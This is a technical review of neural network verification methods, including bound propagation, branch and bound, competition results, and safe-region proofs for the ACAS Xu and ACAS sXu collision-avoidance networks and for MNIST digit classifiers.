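A verifier can put the triangle conditions for every neuron into one linear program, but solving it is slow for a large network. Linear bound propagation is faster. It keeps one line above and one line below each unstable ReLU and substitutes them into the formula for the margin. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes the common backward version, which starts at the output and works back through the layers until only the input variables remain. The calculation above is a small example, in which both ReLUs were replaced with lines to get the bound 1 − x₁ − 2e. Such a formula is easy to minimize over a box, because each variable can be set to whichever of its limits gives the lower value.

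The triangle fixes the upper line, but the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since all of these lie on or below the ReLU. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so a method called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to raise the final bound. Adjusting them doesn't change the bound in the two-neuron example, because the margin subtracts both outputs and so uses only the upper lines.

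Treating several neurons together can also tighten the bounds. In the example, the two outputs can never add up to more than 2e, although each can reach 2e on its own. Adding that constraint would give the exact bound without any splitting. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to find approximations that cover several neurons at once. On ReLU networks, it verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods.

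The same principle works for smooth activation functions, which have no exact linear pieces. For the Mish function, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) fits a chain of straight segments to the curve, shifts the chain to get upper and lower limits, and constructs the bounding lines from those limits.

Tighter bounds generally take longer to compute, so it makes sense to try faster ones first. Maleki and Adibi tested this on MNIST with a fast linear method and a slower but usually tighter one. Using the slow method only where the fast one had failed cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes. It also raised the share of certified images from 22% to 36%, because the slow method alone often failed to finish its calculation.

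### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quick bounds with case splitting. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers are special cases of it. The basic procedure is:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this part of the problem is finished.
2. Otherwise, run the network on a promising point, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the real margin there is zero or less, stop and report a counterexample.
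3. If the real margin is positive, split the problem into two parts and repeat the procedure on each.

The region is safe once every part has a positive bound. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) describe a negative bound without a real counterexample as a false alarm, which is resolved by splitting.

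With e = 0.4 in the two-neuron example, the procedure runs as follows:

- **Whole box.** The triangle bound is 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2. One of the points where it is lowest is (0.4, 0), but the real margin there is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is a false alarm, so the verifier splits on the sign of p.
- **p ≤ 0.** ReLU(p) is zero, so only q needs a triangle. The margin is at least 1 − (q/2 + 0.4), and q is at most 0.8, which gives a bound of 0.2. This half is finished.
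- **p ≥ 0.** ReLU(p) equals p, so the margin is at least 1 − p − (q/2 + 0.4) = 0.6 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. At (0.4, 0.4) this is −0.2, but the real margin is again 0.2. The verifier splits this half on the sign of q.
- **p ≥ 0 and q ≤ 0.** The margin is 1 − p, which is at least 0.2.
- **p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0.** The margin is 1 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.2.

This proves the box safe using three final cases instead of four, because the verifier never had to split the half with p ≤ 0. The saving can be far larger in a network with hundreds of unstable neurons. With e = 0.6, the verifier doesn't need to split the box. The bound for the whole box is −0.8, and the verifier has already found a counterexample at (0.6, 0), where the real margin is −0.2.

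A verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons, as ReluVal does. Suppose it cuts the two-neuron box into n equal strips along x₂ and uses interval bounds in each. In a strip where x₂ runs from s to t, p is at most e + t and q is at most e − s, so p + q is at most 2e + (t − s). Each strip has width 2e/n, so the margin is at least 1 − 2e − 2e/n. With e = 0.4, four strips give a bound of exactly zero, so the proof needs five.

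Splitting the input ranges can work well when a network has only a few inputs, as in the aircraft controller. An image has hundreds, and halving the range of each one would produce too many boxes to check. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore splits only on ReLUs, citing earlier evidence that this is far more efficient for high-dimensional inputs.

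The verifier also has to choose which neuron to split and which part of the problem to work on next. BaBSR, which *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) builds on, takes the part with the lowest bound and uses a quick estimate to choose the neuron whose split will help most. Zhang and colleagues rank the parts by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. This made verification up to 25 times faster on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The gains came mainly on problems with a counterexample. To prove a region safe, a verifier has to finish every part, so the order matters much less.

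### The leading verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The verifier α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition in both years. It combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation, which it runs on graphics processors to handle many parts of a problem at once. The β in its name refers to a technique for including the sign conditions from each split in the bound calculation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that it scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 in the main track. NeuralSAT, which came second with 1,430.2, uses a technique from logic solvers to learn from combinations of signs that lead to a contradiction, much as Reluplex does when it undoes several splits.

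In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400, just ahead of a new entrant called Vibecheck with 2,278.6. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Like α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

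SuperSimple uses an attack and linear bounds but no splitting, so its results give some idea of how much splitting contributes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and competed in fewer categories, which explains some of the gap. Still, a simple attack seems to find most of the counterexamples in these tasks, while proofs seem to depend much more on advanced methods.

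### DeepSafe checked a smaller ball than it proposed

A proof applies only to the exact region the verifier checks. For the aircraft data, that region was the L1 ball with the same centre and radius as the L2 candidate region. Reluplex could not check the L2 ball because L2 distance involves squares, and Reluplex accepts only linear constraints and ReLUs. L1 distance works because it uses absolute values, which are linear on either side of zero.

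The L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, so any counterexample in the L1 ball is also in the original candidate region. But a proof of safety covers only the L1 ball that the verifier checked, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge.

In five dimensions, that part is small:

- The L1 ball has volume (2⁵ / 5!) × r⁵, or about 0.267r⁵.
- The L2 ball has volume (8π² / 15) × r⁵, or about 5.264r⁵.

The proof therefore covers about 5% of the candidate region's volume. The covered part extends the full distance r from the centre when only one variable changes, but only r/√5, or about 0.45r, when all five change by equal amounts. The verifier would not detect a counterexample further out in that direction, even one well inside the original ball.

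A larger L1 ball of radius √5 × r would contain the whole L2 ball, so a proof for it would cover the entire candidate region. But it would have about 2.8 times the volume of the L2 ball and could extend into areas where another label is correct. The digit experiments don't have this problem because their clustering also used L1 distance.

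## What did the method find in aircraft collision avoidance and digit recognition?

Gopinath and colleagues tested DeepSafe on a network that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions and on one that reads handwritten digits. Their verifier proved 18 regions safe for the aircraft network but none for the digit network. These counts come from the 2017 preprint. The abstract of the 2018 version has no counts, only the phrase "many regions which were safe".

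### The aircraft task

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing at the time. It chooses one of five advisories based on seven inputs: the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. "Clear of conflict" means that the drone needn't turn, and the other four advisories are weak or strong turns to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

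The designers originally stored the system's decisions in a lookup table, which lists a score for each advisory in a very large number of situations. The table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate it, and Katz and colleagues report that these need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and takes the other five pieces of information as inputs.

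### Forty regions of one aircraft network

Gopinath and colleagues tested one of the 45 networks. Their clustering method grouped 2,662,704 labeled inputs into 7,100 clusters, averaging 375 inputs each, and left 146 inputs on their own. They then ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

| Outcome | Regions |
|---|---|
| Proved safe | 18 |
| Proved safe for some wrong labels, no answer for the rest | 9 |
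| No answer for any wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not accounted for | 4 |

The preprint reports outcomes for 36 of the 40 regions and doesn't explain what happened to the other four. Half of the 36 were safe, or 45% of all 40.

The 40 regions came from only 0.55% of the clusters, counting single points as clusters, and the 18 safe ones from 0.25%. These clusters were the densest rather than a random sample, so the success rate can't be applied to the rest. Because Reluplex checked L1 balls inside the L2 candidates, each proof covered only about 5% of the proposed region's volume.

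Experts on the system also confirmed that the 18 regions were safe, although the preprint doesn't describe how they checked.

The 12 regions have missing answers partly because verifiers were slow in 2017 and partly because the problem is hard. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the original checks on the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The 2023 competition allowed only 116 seconds for each of its 186 checks on these networks. A current verifier might well settle some of DeepSafe's unfinished regions.

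The preprint also appears to overstate the size of the network. It describes eight hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons each, or 2,400 in total. Katz and colleagues, who introduced these networks as a verification problem, give six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. They count eight layers only when they include the input and output layers, which may explain the mistake. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), which still uses the 45 networks as a benchmark, also gives six layers of 50 neurons. DeepSafe's aircraft results therefore apply to a network one-eighth the size the preprint describes.

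### Checking the counterexamples with experts

Some counterexamples are not faults in the network, as Katz and colleagues had already found with hand-written properties. One property required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later concluded that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

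For the six DeepSafe regions with counterexamples, Gopinath and colleagues asked the networks' developers what would count as a genuine error. The developers wanted counterexamples with the same relative heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Only the distance and direction to the intruder should differ. The researchers therefore fixed the heading and speeds and ran Reluplex again on two slices of each region:

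- **The centroid slice** uses the heading and speeds of the cluster's centroid and keeps the original radius r.
- **The most common slice** uses the combination of heading and speeds that occurs most often in the cluster. If this slice lies at distance d from the centroid, Pythagoras' theorem gives a radius of √(r² − d²), which keeps the search inside the original ball. For example, if r is 10 and d is 6, the new radius is 8.

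The slice at the most common combination of heading and speeds is useful because at least one labelled input always has that combination. A centroid is an average, so its heading and speeds may not match those of any labelled input.

In two of the six regions, Reluplex proved that neither slice contained a counterexample. In the other four, it found counterexamples on one or both slices. In some of them, the network advised a strong left turn where a strong right turn was expected, and in another it advised a strong right turn where "clear of conflict" was expected. The experts accepted these as errors but described them as "small-range or border cases" of little importance.

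The two regions that passed this second test are still not safe regions, because their original counterexamples remain at headings or speeds outside the slices. A slice has only two free variables, so it has zero volume in a five-dimensional ball. The test is a reasonable way to pick out the errors that experts care about most, but a real intruder can fly at speeds between those in the data, so a counterexample outside the slices may not be harmless.

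### Ten regions of a digit network

The digit experiment used the 60,000 MNIST training images. Clustering with L1 distance produced 3,029 single images and 4,524 clusters of more than one image, which held fewer than 13 images on average. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 10 densest clusters, or 0.13% of all clusters including single images, again allowing 12 hours for each.

Reluplex ran nine checks on each of the ten regions and found counterexamples in 88 of the 90. The two exceptions were in the two densest clusters, and both tested the wrong digit with the lowest score at the centroid. The preprint doesn't say whether Reluplex proved that these two checks had no counterexamples or ran out of time. At best, two of the ten regions were targeted safe regions, each for one digit.

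When the researchers converted the counterexamples into images and examined them by eye, they found 1s that the network had labelled as 8, 4 and 3. Gopinath and colleagues did not find this surprising, because networks trained on MNIST were already known to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. But even these small, dense regions failed almost every check.

Reluplex checked the full volume of the digit regions but not of the aircraft regions, which makes the two results harder to compare. Some of the 18 aircraft regions might also have failed a full check.

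### Packing grid points into boxes

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea on a much larger scale. They worked with an early prototype of ACAS sXu, a version of the system for small drones. Its lookup table covers a regular grid of 121 million situations. They trained 50 networks to imitate the table, each with five hidden layers of 30 neurons. They left five out of the robustness test because the table always advises "clear of conflict" in the situations those five handle. The remaining 45 are not the same as the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

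Checking a ball around every grid point would have been slow, since each network had more than 810,000 training points. Such balls would also have crossed the boundaries where the correct advisory changes. Irfan and colleagues instead grouped the points into boxes:

1. Group neighbouring grid points that have the same label. A group can have any shape.
2. Take a point from the group and try to add it to an existing box, stretching the box just far enough to include it.
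3. Accept the larger box if every grid point inside it belongs to the group. Otherwise try the next box.
4. If no existing box can take the point, start a new one there.
5. Repeat until every point in the group is in a box.

For example, suppose a grid has two rows and four columns. The table advises "clear of conflict" everywhere except at the last two points in the top row, where it advises a weak left turn. If the algorithm works through the "clear of conflict" points column by column, its first box covers all four points in the first two columns. The algorithm can't extend this box to the bottom point of the third column, because the box would then also include the top point, which has a different advisory. It therefore starts a second box for the last two points in the bottom row.

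This leaves a gap between the second and third columns. In the top row, the gap is useful because the correct advisory changes somewhere inside it. In the bottom row, the advisory is the same on both sides, so the algorithm has left out an area it could have checked. Irfan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a second pass to recover such areas, but they did not carry out that pass.

The result also depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the points. If it works row by row, it puts the whole bottom row into one box and the first two points of the top row into another. Neither box has any area, although the same points could have produced a square.

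The table gives the intruder's position as a distance and direction, but the networks use Cartesian coordinates. In those coordinates, a box from the table becomes a piece of a ring with two curved edges. The verifier needs straight edges, so the researchers replaced the curves with straight lines just inside the region. As with DeepSafe's L1 balls, a counterexample in the trimmed region is also a counterexample for the original box, but a proof does not cover the thin slivers outside the trimmed region.

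### Measuring how much of a box is safe

DeepSafe treats a region as unsafe even if its only counterexample is in one corner. Irfan and colleagues wanted to know how much of each box was at fault. They first ran the verifier Marabou on the whole box. If it found a counterexample, they split the box into four parts by halving its widest sides, and checked each part separately. They continued until a part was proved safe or had shrunk to 5% of the full range of every input. The robust volume ratio is:

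(volume of the box − volume of the parts that still fail) / volume of the box.

Suppose a box fails, and three of its quarters pass but the fourth fails. The algorithm splits the failed quarter into four sixteenths. If three of these pass and the last one fails at the minimum size, the ratio is 15/16, or about 94%. The true safe share could be higher, because a failed part counts as entirely unsafe even if only a tiny area inside it gets the wrong advisory.

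The median network had about 71,000 boxes. Irfan and colleagues checked a random sample of 36,375 boxes across the 45 networks, about 1% of the total, and Marabou returned an answer for every one. It finished 36,277 of them within 20 minutes each, with a median time of 3 seconds and a mean of 14 seconds. Another 95 needed more processors and up to two hours, and the last three finished within 45 minutes on 96 processor threads.

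The median ratio for the 45 networks was 99.66% and the mean was 97.68%. The ratio was above 95% for 41 networks, above 80% for three others, and 67.03% for the worst. Every network had some counterexamples.

These results are more informative than DeepSafe's, because the researchers sampled boxes at random and counted the safe part of each one. But the boxes leave out the areas around decision boundaries, where a network is most likely to be wrong, so a ratio of 99.66% doesn't mean that the network is right for 99.66% of all inputs. Across the whole table, the networks gave the correct advisory in only 94.4% of situations. That figure can be lower than the volume ratio partly because grid points next to a boundary lie on the faces of their boxes, where errors can take up little volume.

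### Why a wrong advisory need not cause a collision

The same team also proved that, under certain assumptions, a drone following the networks' advisories would avoid collisions. This is consistent with the robustness results because the networks give a new advisory every second, so a mistake may have little effect before a better advisory replaces it. A strong turn in the wrong direction changes the heading by about 3 degrees in one second.

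The proof examines the closed-loop system, meaning the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. It divides all possible encounters into small cells, each covering a range of positions and headings. A collision here means that the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally when they lose vertical separation. The procedure is:

1. Mark every cell where an encounter could begin, with the intruder still far away horizontally or vertically.
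2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. Calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later by following any of those advisories.
4. Repeat from the new cells until a collision cell becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

Because of the second step, the proof does not require the networks to be correct. If a network gives the right advisory in most of a cell and a wrong one in a corner, the analysis follows both and shows that neither leads to a collision.

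The analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million smaller cells it proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,000 feet apart. The same analysis could guarantee only 781 feet for the original lookup table.

This proof depends on strong assumptions. The drone always flies at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. The intruder flies straight, and the drone turns at exactly the rate the advisory requires. (The paper defines a strong turn as 3 degrees per second but lists 3.5 in its model of the aircraft's movement. The same list gives strong left and strong right the opposite signs from the weak turns, so it may contain misprints.)

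Irfan and colleagues then allowed both aircraft's turn rates to vary slightly:

| Permitted variation in turn rate | Guaranteed separation with networks | Guaranteed separation with table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1 degrees per second | 818.9 ft | 410 ft |
| 0.2 degrees per second | 475 ft | 279.5 ft |

At 0.2 degrees per second, the analysis could no longer rule out a collision for either system. The method overestimates which cells the aircraft can reach, so this doesn't mean a collision would happen. When the researchers considered only encounters that begin with both aircraft at the same altitude, the proof for the networks held for variations up to 0.5 degrees per second, the largest they tried.

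### Other speeds can produce collisions

Fixing the speeds removes two of the network's five inputs from the analysis. Bak and Tran (2022) showed how much this can matter in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They studied the original 45 ACAS Xu networks, including the one DeepSafe tested, and let both speeds vary across the system's operating range. They kept the other favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight and a drone that follows every advisory immediately.

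The method works backwards from possible collisions to check whether any could have started from a normal encounter. It usually found such a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was flying too slowly to get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back towards a collision.

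Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for the method because it rarely found collisions. In encounters at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulations found about 17 on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches found none.

Bak and Tran could prove that collisions were impossible at some speeds, but only for a modified system that rounds the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds before running the networks. With the drone at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the proof took about a minute. They also proved it for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's speed. But they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

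These collisions do not disprove Irfan and colleagues' result, which came from different networks, but they do show that a proof for one pair of speeds is weak evidence about other pairs. They also show that having safe regions is not the same as avoiding collisions. The slow drone collided even though the networks issued a turn advisory at the first opportunity, so correct advisories alone may not be enough to prevent a collision.

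### A dense table and a sparse set of examples

Proposing regions from data suits the aircraft problem far better than digit recognition. In the ACAS sXu table, the five inputs to each network form a grid of about 2.4 million situations. The smallest cell has 32 corners, and the table gives the best advisory at each one. If the advisory is the same at all 32, it is reasonable to expect the same advisory inside the cell.

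Nothing similar exists for images, because 784 pixels allow too many combinations for any grid. Almost all the points in a ball around a cluster of digits are therefore unlabelled. The number of inputs also rules out the repeated splitting that Irfan and colleagues used.

The two problems also differ in where the right answer comes from. The aircraft networks are meant to copy the table, so their developers can look up the answer at any grid point. They can sometimes also calculate it from physics. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues did this in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) for a simplified system that tells aircraft to climb or descend. They used the equations of motion to find situations where one advisory could lead to an unavoidable collision but another would not, then used Reluplex to check whether the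 networks ever gave the dangerous one. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 (9.4%) produced a counterexample. Digits have no equations of motion, so only a person looking at an image can judge whether it shows a 3.

With so few inputs, engineers can also correct a network's mistakes one by one. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) describes a design that combines networks with a small lookup table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the design's developers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network agreed with the original table in each one. Where the proof failed, the system stored the original table's answer and used that instead of the network's.

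Christensen and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no region proofs. They run the networks at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever a network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds its readings to the nearest grid point, so the networks never receive an untested input. In simplified versions of the collision avoidance system, the networks were right at 99.65% of grid points for horizontal advisories and 97.77% for vertical ones, and the stored answers corrected the rest. However, the guarantee covers only the rounded readings, while the 2021 design's box proofs also covered the points in between.

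## Why do larger regions become harder to prove safe?

Some candidate regions can't be proved safe because they cross a decision boundary and contain points that get another label. Others are safe, but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it. A complete verifier can tighten these bounds by splitting the problem, but it is then limited by how long the splitting takes. In the two-neuron example, the decision boundary is at e = 0.5, but interval bounds prove safety only up to 0.25 and triangle bounds only up to 1/3, so a proof for e between 1/3 and 0.5 requires splitting.

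*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports an experiment in which all three limits appear. The network classified 88 of the first 100 MNIST test images correctly, and the experiment checked an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around each of the 88. A complete verifier proved 69 balls safe and found counterexamples in the other 19. A method that uses quick bounds without splitting proved only 56 balls safe, so it failed to prove 13 that were safe.

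Checking these balls one at a time took 28 hours. At half the radius, the same verifier took about 2 hours for each of four other sets of 100 images. The comparison is rough because the images were different, but doubling the radius seems to have made verification more than ten times slower.

### More unstable neurons and more cases

Take a neuron in the first hidden layer with weights w₁ to wₙ, and let z be its weighted sum at the centre of an L-infinity ball of radius r. Within the ball, the sum can rise or fall by at most:

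r × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The neuron becomes unstable when the radius times the sum of its absolute weights exceeds |z|. Suppose it has 784 weights of size 0.05, so the sum is 39.2. If z is 2, the neuron stays stable up to a radius of about 0.051, but if z is 0.4, only up to about 0.010. As the ball grows, more neurons become unstable, and none becomes stable again because the larger ball contains every point of the smaller one.

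The effect compounds in later layers, where each neuron's inputs already cover a range of values. The calculated ranges also grow faster than the true ones because each layer adds approximation error. Incomplete verifiers therefore fail more often on deeper networks and larger balls.

Each extra unstable neuron can double the number of sign combinations, so 10 unstable neurons allow up to 1,024 combinations and 100 allow up to about 10³⁰. Often many of these combinations can't occur, especially if the network has few inputs. Each first-layer neuron changes sign along a flat surface. With five inputs, 50 such surfaces divide the input space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, each with its own sign combination, while with 50 or more inputs all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations can occur. This is one reason the aircraft networks are easier to verify than image classifiers with the same number of neurons.

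Verification is NP-complete, but that result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any particular region is hard to verify. If every neuron is stable in a region, one linear program for each wrong label is enough, however large the network is. If k neurons are unstable, 2ᵏ programs for each wrong label are enough. The difficulty therefore depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons.

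*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) measured this growth by running three incomplete verifiers on regions of different widths. Running time was roughly constant for small regions, but grew roughly exponentially with width once the verifiers needed extra steps to tighten the bounds. The lower bound on the margin also followed an exponential curve, so a modest increase in width could make a comfortable proof fail.

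### Finding the largest safe ball

The critical radius of an input is the largest radius at which the ball around it is safe. A ball contains every smaller ball with the same centre, so a proof at one radius also covers all smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius rules out all larger radii. Proofs therefore give a lower bound on the critical radius, and counterexamples found by attacks give an upper bound.

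Binary search narrows the gap by testing a radius near the middle. Suppose a search between 0 and 0.4 finds counterexamples at 0.2 and 0.1 and a proof at 0.05. The critical radius then lies between 0.05 and 0.1. The next query, at 0.075, times out, so the critical radius could be in either half and the search has to try both. It finds a proof at 0.065 and a counterexample at 0.085. If every query in between times out, the search ends with a proved radius of 0.065 and a gap of 0.02.

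Timeouts tend to cluster in this gap because safety proofs and counterexamples are both hardest to find near the critical radius. Just below it, the lowest margin is barely positive, so the bounds have to be almost exact. Just above it, counterexamples may occupy only a tiny area, which makes them hard to find. At much smaller radii, the margin stays well above zero and even loose bounds can prove the ball safe, while at much larger radii counterexamples are usually so common that an attack finds one quickly.

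Bosman, Berger and colleagues ran such searches on 12 MNIST classifiers in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025). They considered 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399 and allowed an hour per query. If every query had returned an answer, eight queries per image would have been enough. Some ran out of time or memory, so the search took 12.7 queries per image on average, and 74 for one image.

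They also tried running several queries at once. If the larger of two radii is safe, the query for the smaller one can stop, and if the smaller one has a counterexample, the query for the larger one can. Running two queries at once reduced the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but used 25% more processor time. Running eight at once reduced the wait to 4,433 seconds but used 2.7 times as much processor time as running one at a time.

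### Measured critical radii

The critical radii varied widely between images. For 11 of the 12 networks, they were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most images have a fairly small critical radius and a few have a much larger one. But each distribution came from at most 100 images, too few to rule out other curves of a similar shape.

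The same radius can therefore be easy to prove safe for one image and impossible for another. The choice of radius can also change which network looks more robust. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on all the training images it classified correctly and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on only 49% and the second on 66%.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images, so these networks were not noticeably more robust around their training images. An image's critical radius also depended on the network, so a radius that is safe for one network is only a rough guide to another. The rank correlation between two networks, which would be 1 if the images had the same order in both, averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images.

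For larger networks, the search often couldn't locate the critical radius precisely. The table gives results for networks with ordinary training, including results on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images. It lists fully connected networks separately from convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

| Networks | Images with failed queries inside the gap | Images with no answer at any radius | Average gap |
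|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two fully connected | 5% and 19% | 0% | 0.002–0.003 |
| MNIST, two convolutional | 76% and 78% | 0% | 0.012–0.016 |
| GTSRB, two fully connected | 25% and 63% | 0% | 0.005–0.010 |
| GTSRB, two convolutional | 85% and 86% | 0% | 0.013–0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, three networks | 12% to 44% | 19% to 30% | 0.004–0.008 |

The gaps for fully connected MNIST networks are close to 0.002, the distance between neighbouring radii in the search, so those results are about as precise as the method allows. The CIFAR-10 gaps look small only because the average leaves out images for which no query succeeded. The verifier was α,β-CROWN for all but the fully connected MNIST networks, so a weak verifier doesn't explain these failures.

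### Why splitting the input works only with a few variables

If a verifier can't prove a box safe but can prove boxes half as wide, it can divide the box and prove each piece. Halving every side of a five-dimensional box gives 2⁵ = 32 pieces, which is manageable. The sentence boxes in the verification competition have 30 dimensions, so halving every side would give 2³⁰ pieces, or about 1.07 billion. A box around an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, would give about 10²³⁶ pieces.

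In high dimensions, a verifier that can prove only a box slightly narrower than the candidate region can leave nearly all of the region's volume unproved. If the proved box is 10% narrower along every axis, it fills 59% of the candidate region in five dimensions, 4% in 30 dimensions, and a fraction of about 10⁻³⁶ in 784 dimensions.

A verifier can halve only some sides, because some variables affect the margin more than others. In the two-neuron example, cutting only the range of x₂ into five parts was enough. But an image classifier usually depends on many pixels at once, and cutting the ranges of a few may hardly improve the bound. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

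Splitting the input works well if the region has few dimensions, even if each image has many pixels. For example, making a photograph brighter changes every pixel, but a single number describes the change. The possible results form a line through the image space, and a verifier can cut that line into segments. However, the proof covers only changes in brightness, because varying individual pixels separately moves the image off the line.

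### Reusing work from earlier queries

A search for the largest safe region involves many similar queries, so a verifier can save time by reusing the results of one query in the next.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's VeeP moves along a line, such as increasing brightness, and proves one segment at a time. Segments that are too short require too many proofs, while proofs of segments that are too long take too long or fail. VeeP uses the running times and margin bounds from the last few segments to predict the best length for the next one. It models the width proved per second as proportional to δ × exp(−βδ), where δ is the segment's length and β describes how quickly the running time grows with length. This rate is highest at δ = 1/β. For example, if the running time doubles with every extra 0.01 of length, the best length is about 0.014, unless the predicted margin bound reaches zero first.

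A wrong prediction wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because an ordinary verifier still checks every segment. For AlexNet, an image classifier with 600,000 neurons, the team set the brightness target at the nearest failure they found. Within three hours, VeeP covered 92% of that distance on average, while repeatedly halving the segments that failed covered only 6%.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's BaVerLy tries to verify the balls around several images together, grouping images that activate mostly the same neurons. It analyses each ball separately through the early layers, then combines the balls and tries to complete the proof for the whole group at once. If this fails, BaVerLy removes the ball that appears to be causing the problem and checks it alone, reusing the bounds already calculated.

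The researchers combine the balls at a later layer because the input images are too far apart. Even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in at least one pixel, so a box around both balls would contain many unrelated images. When the researchers drew one box around each group of input balls, they proved at most two balls safe in ten hours. With their normal method, they settled all 98 in less than an hour and a half. This suggests that image regions covering several examples, as DeepSafe's do, may be hard to prove safe, although the failed version also lacked the step that removes a problematic ball.

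*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search within a single query. Its tool, BMiner, estimates how many splits will make the margin bound positive and jumps ahead, rather than recalculating the bound after every split. If the bound starts at −6 and rises to −4 after two splits, it is rising by 1 per split, so BMiner tries six splits next. It then searches backwards or forwards for the exact point where the bound becomes positive. This point is the "verdict boundary" in the title, not a boundary between safe and unsafe radii. BMiner skips some bound calculations, but it still has to check the other side of every split.

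*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the search tree and extra constraints from a solved query to "warm start" another query in SYMPHONY, a general-purpose optimiser. This worked best from one safe radius to another. It also settled 170 queries that had timed out, starting each from a nearby radius already proved safe. Reusing work from another image reduced the average time by about 85%, and reusing work from another network reduced it by 64%. Reuse between networks was less consistent, with 54 of the 133 queries running faster and 43 running slower.

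| Method | Networks timed | Compared with | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeeP | Two photo classifiers with 311,000 and 444,000 neurons | Halving failed segments; equal segments | 4.4 times faster; 10.2 times faster |
| BaVerLy | Five digit and photo classifiers with 500 to 7,144 ReLUs | MIPVerify, one ball at a time | 2.3 times faster on average, 4.1 times at best |
| BMiner, better version | Five digit and photo classifiers | α,β-CROWN | 17–29% less time on average; 45% less at best, 17% more at worst |
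| Warm starts | Three small digit classifiers | SYMPHONY starting afresh | 89–97% less time between safe radii; five times as long between radii with counterexamples |

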